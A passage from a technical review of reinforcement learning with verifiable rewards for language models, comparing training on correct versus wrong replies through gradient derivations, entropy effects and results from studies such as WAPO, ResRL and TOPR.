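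$$\sum_i A_i\big(\mathbb{1}[k = s_i] - p_k\big) = \sum_{i:\, s_i = k} A_i - p_k \sum_i A_i = \sum_{i:\, s_i = k} A_i$$

because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Suppose two correct replies out of 8 begin with one token, four wrong ones with another and two wrong ones with a third. With the GRPO advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the summed changes are +3.46, −2.31 and −1.15, and every token that no reply used gets zero. So at that position the logits of untried tokens do not rise in proportion to their probabilities. They keep their proportions to one another and gain or lose only when the softmax rescales. Redistribution by prior belief returns further along, after the replies have diverged, at any point that only failed replies reach.

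*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tracked short sequences of tokens during training. It concluded that training on correct replies makes the model more likely to repeat sequences from earlier successes, while training on wrong replies helps it produce sequences it has not written before.

### Likely and unlikely tokens

Whether a penalty spreads probability out or concentrates it depends on which token it hits. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work this out by following the logit changes through the softmax. For a small step, a token $i$ that the model did not draw changes in probability by

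$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, A\, p_i\,\big(C - p_s - p_i\big), \qquad C = \sum_k p_k^2$$

The quantity $C$ is the average probability of the tokens the model draws, so it is high when the model is confident and low when it is undecided. YSS and colleagues use $C$ as a threshold, calling a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least $C$ and a valley if it is lower. Either kind of token can have a positive or negative advantage, which gives four kinds of update. The researchers predict that entropy falls when training rewards a peak or penalizes a valley, and rises when training rewards a valley or penalizes a peak.

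In the easy example $C$ is 0.365, so only the 0.50 option is a peak. The entropy before the update is 1.65 bits. With a step size of 1, the four kinds of update give these results:

| Update | Probabilities after | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the 0.50 option (peak) | 0.67, 0.18, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Reward the 0.05 option (valley) | 0.39, 0.28, 0.16, 0.16 | 1.90 |
| Penalize the 0.50 option (peak) | 0.32, 0.43, 0.19, 0.06 | 1.73 |
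| Penalize the 0.05 option (valley) | 0.58, 0.28, 0.12, 0.01 | 1.43 |

All four rows agree with the predictions, though the two valley rows are surprising. Rewarding the 0.05 option also slightly raises the probability of the 0.15 option, which the model did not draw, because the reward takes so much probability from the leading option. Penalizing the 0.05 option raises every other logit, but it raises the leading option's most, so the 0.15 option loses probability after rescaling.

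Penalties preserve alternatives only when the penalized token was likely. Penalizing an unlikely token makes the model's most likely token even more probable, whether or not it is right. In the hard example, if the model samples the wrong answer that has a 4% probability and is penalized, the two leading wrong answers both become more likely and the right answer falls from 1% to 0.65%.

The predictions for valleys and for the single most probable token have been proved for small steps. A peak that is not the most probable token can be an exception. YSS and colleagues give the example of probabilities 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40, where the 0.40 token is just above $C$, which is 0.391, yet a reward for it would raise entropy. The predictions can also fail when steps are large. In the easy example, the right answer is a valley at 0.30, and a small reward for it does raise entropy. But the full step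 in the earlier table lifts its probability above that of the token that was most probable before, and entropy ends lower, at 1.55 bits.

In three small models, YSS and colleagues found that valley tokens are much rarer than peaks and occur where the model is uncertain, which is also where it is likely to choose a method. When they trained on one kind of update at a time, entropy moved in the predicted direction each time. Their own method drops all penalties.

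### Rewards and penalties have the same average gradient

So far each update has come from a single draw or a single group. Averaged over everything the model might write, the contrast between rewarding successes and penalizing failures disappears. The derivation needs only that each reply is either correct or wrong. Let $P$ be the total probability of the correct replies to a prompt and $Q$ that of the wrong ones. For any setting of the parameters,

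$$P + Q = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta P = -\nabla_\theta Q$$

Scoring correct replies 1 and wrong ones 0 makes the expected reward $P$, with gradient $\nabla P$. Scoring correct replies 0 and wrong ones −1 makes it $-Q$, with gradient $-\nabla Q$, which equals $\nabla P$ because $P + Q = 1$. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues separate, one for successes and one for failures, therefore differ only by a constant.

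The easy example confirms this if both of the smaller options are also wrong. Rewarding only the right answer changes the four logits by −0.15, +0.21, −0.045 and −0.015 on average, and penalizing only the wrong answers produces the same average changes. The third option's logit rises whenever the model draws another wrong answer and gets a penalty, but the model draws the third option itself 15% of the time, and the large drops from those draws outweigh the gains.

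Without a baseline, failed replies that score 0 contribute nothing to the update, because it multiplies their direction by zero. By the same identity, they still become less probable on average as the correct replies become more probable.

With a baseline, wrong replies contribute directly to the update, and their share of the average gradient depends on the prompt. If the baseline equals $P$, the probability of a correct reply, then correct replies have the advantage $1-P$ and contribute $(1-P)\nabla P$ to the average gradient. Wrong replies have the advantage $-P$ and contribute $P\,\nabla P$. They therefore supply 25% of the average gradient on a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time, and 1% on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time.

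When nearly everything the model writes is wrong, the wrong replies push it in many directions that mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is smaller than their number or total weight suggests. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, which, as *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) emphasises, gives the correct and the wrong replies in a mixed group equal total weight. *HPO* (2026) observes that when success is rare, replies with negative advantages outnumber those with positive ones even among groups that contain both. At a 10% success rate and 8 replies per group, the ratio is about 4.7 to 1.

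### Where the difference comes from

In practice, the two kinds of training produce clearly different models. Zhu and colleagues report that training with penalties alone produces much more varied replies. If the average gradients are identical, the difference must come from factors the derivation leaves out.

Training uses a finite number of replies, so its estimate of the average update varies with the sample. In the earlier one-parameter example, with a 25% chance of success, rewarding only successes gave an estimate with a variance of 0.105. Scoring failures −1 and successes 0 gives the same average with a variance of 0.012. At a 75% chance of success, the two variances swap. In that example, penalties therefore give a steadier signal on hard prompts, and rewards give a steadier one on easy prompts.

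Chance can also remove variety. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each with a probability of 0.50, and no wrong ones, so penalties for failures have no effect. Rewards without a baseline raise whichever answer the model draws. With a step size of 1, that answer jumps to 0.73, which makes it more likely to be drawn and rewarded again. The average logit change is zero at every step, yet over many draws one answer tends to gain most of the probability by chance. A group baseline prevents this when every reply in the group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. It does not prevent it in mixed groups, where a correct answer drawn twice gets twice the push of one drawn once.

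Replies also affect one another's updates because they share the same parameters. The network's last layer turns an internal vector, the hidden state, into logits. Its update is a sum over tokens of each token's logit changes multiplied by its hidden state. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that the hidden states of failed replies differ from one another far more than those of correct replies. When training gives failures extra weight, their differences tend to cancel in the sum and leave what they have in common. In these experiments on programming problems, the common part was a direction that suppressed non-code tokens. Suppressing them is useful early in training but teaches the model little about how to solve a particular problem.

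The identity fails when training reuses replies from an older model, because $P$ and $Q$ are sums over what the current model would write. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the baseline then does more than reduce noise. A negative baseline pulls the policy towards the older model, and a positive one pushes it away. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives every failure zero weight, which loses information when the replies are old.

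Length normalisation has a similar effect on fresh replies. Many implementations, including the objective of Zhu and colleagues, divide each reply's update by its number of tokens, so each token of a 100-token reply counts ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token reply. The gradients of $P$ and $-Q$ match only if every reply has the same weight. If wrong replies tend to be longer than correct ones, dividing by length weakens the penalties relative to the rewards.

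GRPO's division by the standard deviation is less harmful when rewards are right-or-wrong, because it then mainly changes the weight of each prompt. With graded rewards, it can change the direction of the average gradient, as *GradAlign* (2026) proves with a three-option example. In a group of two replies, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their scores differ. Graded rewards also make it less clear what counts as a failure, since the same reply can score above the average in one group and below it in another.

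The point at which clipping stops an update depends on the update's sign. YSS and colleagues found that the ratio between new and old probabilities varies most for unlikely tokens, so clipping removes their updates most often. Penalizing unlikely tokens lowers entropy, so clipping penalized tokens more strictly can raise it. In their runs, stricter clipping of these tokens did not make training more stable.

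Finally, the optimiser usually rescales the gradient before applying it. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by the root-mean-square size of its recent gradients. If one parameter receives a gradient of 1 at every step and another receives 100 at one step in a hundred, their average gradients are equal, but the root-mean-square sizes are 1 and 10, so Adam moves the second parameter only about a tenth as far on average. On hard prompts, penalties resemble the first parameter's small, steady gradients, and rewards resemble the second's large, rare ones.

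## Training on successes, on failures, and on both

Theory gives several reasons why rewards and penalties might produce different models, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. The direct test is to run the same training twice, discarding the wrong replies in one run and the correct ones in the other. Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training it on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Correct replies scored +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline, so the run on wrong replies never rewarded a correct one.

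### One signal at a time

The table gives the percentage of MATH's 5,000 test problems that each model solved in at least one of $k$ tries.

| Training | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
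| Failures, plus successes at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone raised single-try accuracy by 12.5 points, to within a point of GRPO and PPO, which train on both successes and failures. Training on successes alone did slightly worse on a single try. With four tries per problem, the resulting model already solved fewer problems than the starting model, and with 256 tries it solved about 285 fewer. Failure-only training matched the starting model at 256 tries.

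The ranking for single tries was different on two smaller mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems), where success-only training had the highest accuracy of any method. It scored 11.6% on AIME and 62.6% on AMC23, against 10.0% and 60.9% for failure-only training. At 256 tries the failure-only model was ahead again, solving 16 problems against 13 on AIME and 40 against 37 on AMC23. Each of these leads is three problems, so the evidence for the effect at large $k$ comes mainly from MATH.

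The entropy measurements fit this pattern. Under failure-only training, entropy on the test problems stayed close to the starting model's. Under success-only training it dropped quickly, while accuracy rose fast at first and then levelled off. GRPO and PPO fell in between.

Zhu and colleagues then combined the two signals but multiplied the reward for successes by 0.1. This variant tied with PPO for the best single-try accuracy on MATH and kept nearly all of the starting model's performance at 256 tries. It is less clear whether the weight of 0.1 caused these results. The gradients of the two signals are equal on average, so this weighting gives an average gradient of $1.1\,\nabla P$ and equal weighting gives $2\,\nabla P$, which differ only in size. Any benefit from the weighting must therefore come from noise, clipping and other departures from the average. The comparison with PPO and GRPO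 doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because those two also used a baseline and a KL penalty, and the results include no run with equal weights and otherwise identical settings.

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that writes long workings and a mode that answers without them. They trained only the second mode, so they knew in advance that the model had a better way of solving the problems. In thinking mode, the model solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on a single try. Failure-only training brought the other mode up to 94.0%, and GRPO to 93.9%. Success-only training did not improve the model, and it reduced pass@k on MATH and AMC23. They attribute this to rewards strengthening the kind of reply the model already favoured in that mode, while penalties pushed it towards the alternative. The experiment is good evidence that penalties can bring out a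 skill the model already has, but it did not test whether they can teach a new one.

### Nearly matching GRPO with correct replies alone

Training on successes alone did much better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Its simplest method, RAFT, uses rejection sampling: the model writes 4 replies per problem and is fine-tuned on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. The training problems came from Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. The researchers used the same Qwen model as Zhu and colleagues, plus a smaller Llama model, and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks with 16 replies per problem.

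| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (successes only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (successes only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient, scores of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Plain policy gradient without all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and within 0.8 on Llama. The plain policy gradient, which rewards successes and penalizes failures equally, finished 2 to 3 points below RAFT++ on both models, so penalties at full weight hurt performance.

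Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the data and the algorithm one at a time, on the Llama model, to find the source of the harm. Dropping every problem whose 4 replies were all wrong gave the largest improvement over the plain policy gradient. Dropping problems whose 4 replies were all correct helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. They conclude that GRPO outperforms the plain method mainly because it automatically removes the all-wrong groups, since every reply in a group with identical scores gets zero advantage.

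That conclusion doesn't quite fit one of the paper's runs. Subtracting the group's average reward, without any other change, also gives an all-wrong group zero advantage. If removing those groups were the whole explanation, this run should have improved too, but its reward did not rise and the model drifted further from the starting model. The experiment does show that all-wrong groups hurt this model when every reply in them receives a raw penalty, but it doesn't show how much of GRPO's lead comes from avoiding them.

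Success-only training with RAFT++ also lost variety, as Zhu and colleagues had found. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the unlikely tokens of a correct reply gain more probability in one round, kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training on Llama. Loosening this limit can therefore help preserve variety, as penalties can.

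### When penalties make training collapse

YSS and colleagues report the results least favorable to penalties. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on about 20,000 mathematics problems and kept only the updates from replies with negative advantages. The reward rose quickly and later collapsed. Training only on replies with positive advantages worked about as well as training on all replies.

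Training only on failures penalizes both likely and unlikely tokens, and each penalty failed when the researchers applied it alone. Penalizing only the tokens the model considered likely spread probability over so many alternatives that the output became random text. Penalizing only the unlikely tokens often improved the reward at first, but later made the model overconfident and repetitive. Rewarding only the unlikely tokens of successful replies also led to collapse, while rewarding only the likely ones was stable but soon stopped improving the model.

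These runs led to their method, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO). It computes advantages within a group as GRPO does, then replaces every negative one with zero:

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \max(A_i, 0)\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio, $T_i$ is the length of reply $i$ and $T$ is a fixed maximum length, so a short reply doesn't get more weight per token than a long one.

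WAPO still uses the failures to compute the baseline. With right-or-wrong rewards and advantages measured from the group's average, it keeps only the correct replies' share of the average gradient, $(1-P)\nabla P$, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time has one ninth of the weight of a problem it solves 10% of the time. A group whose 8 replies are all correct contributes nothing, whereas in the success-only runs of Zhu and colleagues each of those replies would have received a reward of +1.

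YSS and colleagues compared WAPO with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. DAPO changes the clipping and the length weighting, and GSPO clips whole replies instead of single tokens. Half of the tests were in mathematics. The other half, OTT-QA and HotpotQA, required the model to search a collection of documents and combine what it found. Each cell shows WAPO's score followed by the best score among the other three methods.

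| Test | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 37.4 / 27.6 | 29.6 / 32.6 | 13.7 / 10.5 |
| HotpotQA | 45.8 / 41.3 | 43.6 / 42.4 | 34.9 / 24.4 |
| MATH-500 | 78.9 / 79.5 | 74.9 / 75.9 | 66.9 / 67.2 |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 62.0 / 65.2 | 57.6 / 58.8 | 42.8 / 44.3 |

WAPO had the best score in five of the six question-answering runs but in none of the six mathematics runs, where it trailed the best score by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The paper's summary that WAPO matches or outperforms the alternatives therefore somewhat overstates its mathematics results. WAPO has a clearer advantage in stability, since none of its 12 runs collapsed, whereas 6 DAPO runs and 1 GRPO run did.

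The question-answering results don't strictly compare successes with failures, because replies could earn partial credit, mostly for word overlap with the reference answer. WAPO trained on every reply that scored above its group's average, so in a weak group it could train on a reply that was largely wrong.

WAPO also beat RAFT++ and a version of Zhu and colleagues' success-only training when all three were used to train SmolLM3-3B on the same mathematics problems. RAFT++ divides each reply's update by the reply's length, and late in training the model's replies often shrank to little more than a bare answer. The version of Zhu and colleagues' method plateaued early, but it left out the probability ratios used in the original, so the plateau is weaker evidence against the original method.

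### Penalizing the error and sparing the rest

If a wrong solution has nine sound steps and one mistake, a penalty on the whole solution also discourages the sound steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues had already tried to separate sound steps from mistakes in 2024, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*. They estimated the value of each step by having the model complete the solution several times from that point and counting how many completions reached the right answer. If 4 out of 5 completions succeed after the third step and none succeed after the fourth, the fourth step is probably the error, and training can penalize it without penalizing the first three.

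Adding these step-level penalties improved the model about as much as eight times more synthetic training data would have. This figure compares amounts of data, not how much a wrong reply teaches relative to a correct one. The benefit also depended on locating the bad step, which takes a lot of computation. Checking a ten-step solution with 5 completions per step requires 50 extra completions. The models are from an earlier generation, but later work still faces the same problem.

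Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use a cheaper signal, the model's own hidden states. For two tokens with logit changes $\delta_1, \delta_2$ and hidden states $x_1, x_2$, the overlap between their updates to the network's last layer is

$$\langle \delta_1, \delta_2 \rangle \cdot \langle x_1, x_2 \rangle$$

A penalty on a token in a wrong reply can undo much of the reward for the same token in a correct reply if the token's hidden states in the two replies are similar. The method reduces penalties where that risk is high. To estimate the risk, it finds the main directions in which the hidden states of the correct replies to each problem vary, then measures how much of a penalized token's hidden state lies outside those directions.

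Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and those from correct replies all lie along the horizontal axis. Two tokens from wrong replies have hidden states $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 4)$. Removing the horizontal part leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 4)$. The method squares the length of what is left and divides by the number of dimensions, which gives 0.5 and 8. The first token gets a light penalty because it resembles the correct replies, and the second gets a heavy one. In the full method, the weight ranges from a chosen minimum to 1, depending on how the token compares with others in the group.

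On Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 57.0 across six mathematics benchmarks, against 52.1 for Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant and 53.1 for GRPO. Its lead over the weighted variant was 1.1 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.8 on the 8-billion one. The full method also adjusts the reward for length, so these scores don't measure the effect of sparing shared steps alone. The method's comparison with correct replies also has limits, because a subtle mistake may closely resemble sound reasoning. And when every reply to a problem is wrong, there are no hidden states from correct replies to compare with.

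### Near misses

Wrong replies that look almost right are the hardest to penalize precisely, but they may also be the most informative. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, then chose the option with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{correct copy}}(\text{answer}) - \log p_{\text{wrong copy}}(\text{answer})$$

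The second copy learns to make wrong answers more likely, so subtracting it counts against those answers. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Mistral-7B started at 60.0%. Fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers raised it to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the extra gain came when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1 point on average. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar gain, from 54.9% with correct answers alone to 73.2% with both.

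The researchers then varied the wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, the near miss was "salt water", the irrelevant answer came from another science question, and the unrelated answer was a phrase about playing the piano from a different test. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than fine-tuning on correct answers alone. A phrase about the piano can't teach a model much chemistry, so part of the gain probably comes from the subtraction, which can cancel a preference for answers that are merely common or fluent.

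This experiment is evidence that near misses help a system tell answers apart. It does not show that penalizing near misses improves what a model writes, because the two-copy system can't easily generate text and neither copy receives a penalty during training.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of writing. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to produce convincing wrong solutions. The reward was highest for well-formatted replies with a wrong answer and reasoning that a reward model and a language-model judge rated as sound. The model they wanted to improve had already been through reinforcement learning. They paired its correct replies with the convincing wrong solutions and trained it on the pairs with DPO.

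The convincing mistakes improved all three models slightly. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the gains were about 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 for Llama3.1-8B. The paper calculates its averages by dividing the sum of the seven scores by eight, and the 2.03% improvement in its abstract doesn't follow from its results table. The most striking gain, from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024, is 11 more correct replies out of 300.

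The same procedure worked less well when the rejected reply in each pair was an ordinary wrong one from normal sampling. All three models then scored below the reinforcement-learning result, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, so the choice of failures can determine whether further training helps or hurts. An automated review found that ordinary wrong replies mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within an orderly argument, which may explain the difference.

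Reliable labels also mattered, because near misses helped only when they were known to be wrong. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without prior reinforcement learning and dropped the requirement that rejected solutions be wrong, the model's average on five mathematics tests fell to 27.0, from 33.3 with no training. With the requirement in place, it rose to 34.5.

### Why the experiments disagree

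The studies disagree less when compared on the same measure. Zhu and colleagues found success-only training 2.2 points behind GRPO on a single try, and Xiong and colleagues found it 0.2 points behind with the same Qwen model. Both results indicate that training on correct replies alone achieves most of GRPO's single-try accuracy. The large loss that Zhu and colleagues found appears when the model gets many tries. Xiong and colleagues reported average accuracy, which doesn't reveal such a loss.

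WAPO's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that success-only training destroys variety. After training on NuminaMath-LEAN, SmolLM3-3B solved 25.9% of AIME 2025 problems on a single try with either WAPO or GRPO. With 32 tries, it solved 66.7% with WAPO and 60.0% with GRPO, a difference of two problems. One likely reason is that WAPO's baseline keeps the model's solutions from narrowing by chance on problems it already solves every time. There is good evidence that success-only training with raw rewards reduces variety, but not every method that drops the penalties has this effect.

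The model's strength relative to its training problems matters more for penalties. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems before training, while Llama-3.2-3B averaged 13% on Xiong and colleagues' harder set of benchmarks. If every training problem were as hard as the average test problem, a group of 8 replies from the Qwen model would be entirely wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a group of 4 from the Llama model 57% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the first figure is too low, but the difference between the models is still large. Penalizing a wrong reply does little good when the model's other likely replies are also wrong, which is consistent with the damage that Xiong and colleagues attributed to all-wrong groups.

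The length of training explains much of the conflict over failure-only runs. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably over hundreds of updates, but not when they included successes at a weight of 0.1. YSS and colleagues saw fast learning followed by collapse. The two studies therefore agree on the course of failure-only training and differ mainly in which part they emphasise. Penalties alone can work for a short run on a capable model, and a small reward for successes appears to make longer runs safer.

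Clipping may help explain the difference. YSS and colleagues set GRPO's limit $\varepsilon$ to 9, after finding that it worked best in their setup, while Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both used 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 9$, the lower limit on the probability ratio, $1 - \varepsilon$, is negative. The ratio can't be negative, so clipping never stops a penalty, however far the token's probability has fallen. This makes GRPO's penalties harsher than in the other two studies, although GRPO collapsed in only one of the 12 settings YSS and colleagues tested. The number of updates per batch does not account for the difference, since Zhu and colleagues took four, as did YSS and colleagues in mathematics, while Xiong and colleagues took two.

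The largest gap in the case for penalties is the limited evidence from model families other than Qwen. Zhu and colleagues concentrated on Qwen models because these reason well, and they list this as a limitation. In the Llama runs of Xiong and colleagues, GRPO finished slightly ahead of RAFT++, which supports using both signals, but the runs also show that badly applied penalties are worse than none. The SmolLM3 runs confirm that failure-only training brings early gains, but they don't show that those gains last.

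Lin and colleagues partly replicated the weighted variant's results, again on Qwen. The variant beat GRPO by 11.6 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 5.7 on the 8-billion one, but lost by 1.0 on the 4-billion one. The programming results were also mixed. The weighted variant earned a higher rating than GRPO on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site (1,341 against 1,268). On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, its average score was lower (32.8 against 39.5). GRPO stayed ahead there even when each model had 16 tries (55.1 against 52.3), although extra weight on failures is supposed to help most when a model has many tries.

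## Why the feedback is given on the model's own replies

In most of the experiments on successes and failures, the model itself wrote the replies that the checker scored. Generating replies takes more computing time than any other part of the training, while reusing replies from an earlier version of the model, or replies published by another developer, would take almost none. There are three reasons to generate new replies anyway. The policy gradient is by definition an average over the current model's replies, penalties on replies from elsewhere can wreck a model, and feedback on the model's own replies addresses mistakes it actually makes. Xu and colleagues rely on the last reason when they describe feedback as tailored to the current model. This reason is the most intuitive, but the evidence for it is the most mixed.

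### The average in the policy gradient

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient algorithm, as an estimate from samples that the current policy generates. If the replies come from another source, such as an older version of the model, the same calculation still produces an update, but that update generally no longer estimates the gradient of the expected reward.

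The baseline shows what goes wrong. Treat each reply as a single choice with its own logit. Averaged over stored replies, subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the logit of reply $k$ by

$$\eta\, b\,(\pi_k - \mu_k)$$

which is zero for every reply only if the two distributions match. Suppose a reply makes up half of the stored data, the current model gives it a probability of 0.1, and the baseline is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the baseline alone lowers the reply's logit by $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.10$ at every step, whether the reply is right or wrong. On fresh replies, the same baseline has no effect on average.

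Importance weighting corrects the error exactly. It multiplies each stored reply's update by the ratio of its current probability to its stored one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

Replies from an older model can be weighted by the ratio of their probability under the current model to their probability under the old one, so a reply that the current model would write twice as often counts double. This correction has a high variance because a reply's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token reply is 1.01 times as probable as before, the reply's weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each token is 0.99 times as probable, the weight is about 0.00004. A few replies can therefore dominate a batch.

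The definition doesn't rule out learning from old replies by other means. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets group-based updates as off-policy in their own right. It also argues that a loss function from the Kimi models' developers is a principled objective for training on old replies.

### A penalty with no bound

Wrong replies cause most of the trouble in a stored collection. Le Roux and colleagues consider a fixed set of replies drawn from $\mu$, with a reward of +1 for correct ones and −1 for wrong ones. Plain policy gradient steps on this set maximise

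$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\;\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the first sum has a maximum. The second part of the objective has no maximum, because $-\log\pi(y)$ grows without limit as the probability of a wrong reply approaches zero. It rises from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 4.6 at 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million. The objective therefore keeps improving as a very unlikely wrong reply becomes even less likely, and this gain can outweigh a loss on the correct replies.

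The same problem appears in the logits. A penalty lowers the logit of the penalized reply in proportion to $1-\pi$, as the token-level update showed. The table shows what happens to a wrong reply that had a probability of 0.5 when a developer stored it.

| Current probability | Downward push, unweighted | Weight (current / stored probability) | Downward push, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
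| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The unweighted push nearly doubles as the reply becomes rare in the model's output. With fresh replies this does little harm, because a model rarely writes a reply it gives a low probability. At a probability of 0.1, it writes the reply one time in ten, so the average push per draw is 0.09. In the stored data the reply still appears half the time, so the average push is 0.45. Weighting reduces this to $0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.09$, the same as the on-policy figure.

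Rewards on stored correct replies don't have this problem, because the upward push shrinks as the reply becomes more likely. The push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, 0.1 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99.

Penalties that push a wrong reply's probability towards zero do harm only through their side effects. They change the probabilities of good replies, because the model uses the same parameters for all replies, and they make whichever reply is already most likely even more likely.

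### TOPR's asymmetric rule

Le Roux and colleagues designed their method, TOPR, around this difference between rewards and penalties. A correct reply keeps its full weight however old it is. A wrong reply gets the weight

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)$$

so the penalty fades as the model stops writing that reply. The cap of 1 prevents a wrong reply that has become more likely from producing an enormous update.

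Correct replies could also take the importance weight, but that would slow learning from the replies whose probability most needs to rise. If a correct reply's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its stored value, perhaps as a side effect of penalties on similar replies, its weight would be 0.01 and the model would take a long time to relearn it.

The asymmetry also has a mathematical justification. Giving a reply its full weight amounts to replacing the ratio $x = \pi/\mu$ in the objective with $1+\log x$, which is never larger than $x$. For correct replies, the substitute is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and training raises that bound. For wrong replies, the sign reverses and the substitute overestimates the true value. At $x = 0.01$, a wrong reply's true contribution is −0.01, but the substitute gives about +3.6. As $x$ falls further, the substitute keeps rising, although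 the true contribution can never exceed 0.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and they then trained it with each method for a single pass over this fixed collection, without a KL penalty. The plain policy gradient did well at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. PPO made little progress because most replies soon fell outside its clipping range and no longer contributed to the update. DPO did better, but TOPR reached clearly higher accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's single-try accuracy.

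Training on the correct replies alone was stable but scored well below TOPR on GSM8K. The wrong replies were therefore useful too, even in stored data, once the weighting limited their effect. The gain came largely from problems the model had rarely or never solved.

Truncating the weights matters less when fewer replies are wrong and the size of updates is tightly limited. In the standard setup, with about a third of the replies wrong and a limit on the gradient's size, full importance weighting performed as well as TOPR. When the researchers raised the share of wrong replies to 60% and loosened the limit, full weighting made the model worse, whereas TOPR still improved it. With full weighting, 31% of the model's solutions were bad by the end, up from 12% at the start.

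The best mix contained many more wrong replies than correct ones. The researchers varied the balance through the baseline $c$, which gives each correct reply a weight of $1-c$ and each wrong one a weight of $1+c$. In a collection that is half correct, a baseline of 0.6 reduces the effective share of correct replies to 20%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of around 10–20% on both GSM8K and MATH. A later experiment with several rounds of training kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

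### Lowering the baseline instead

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) try a simpler remedy in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They leave out importance weights and lower the baseline. The lower baseline strengthens the rewards and weakens the penalties. They reason that a model can learn from its own failures but has less to learn from another model's failures, since it might never have made them itself.

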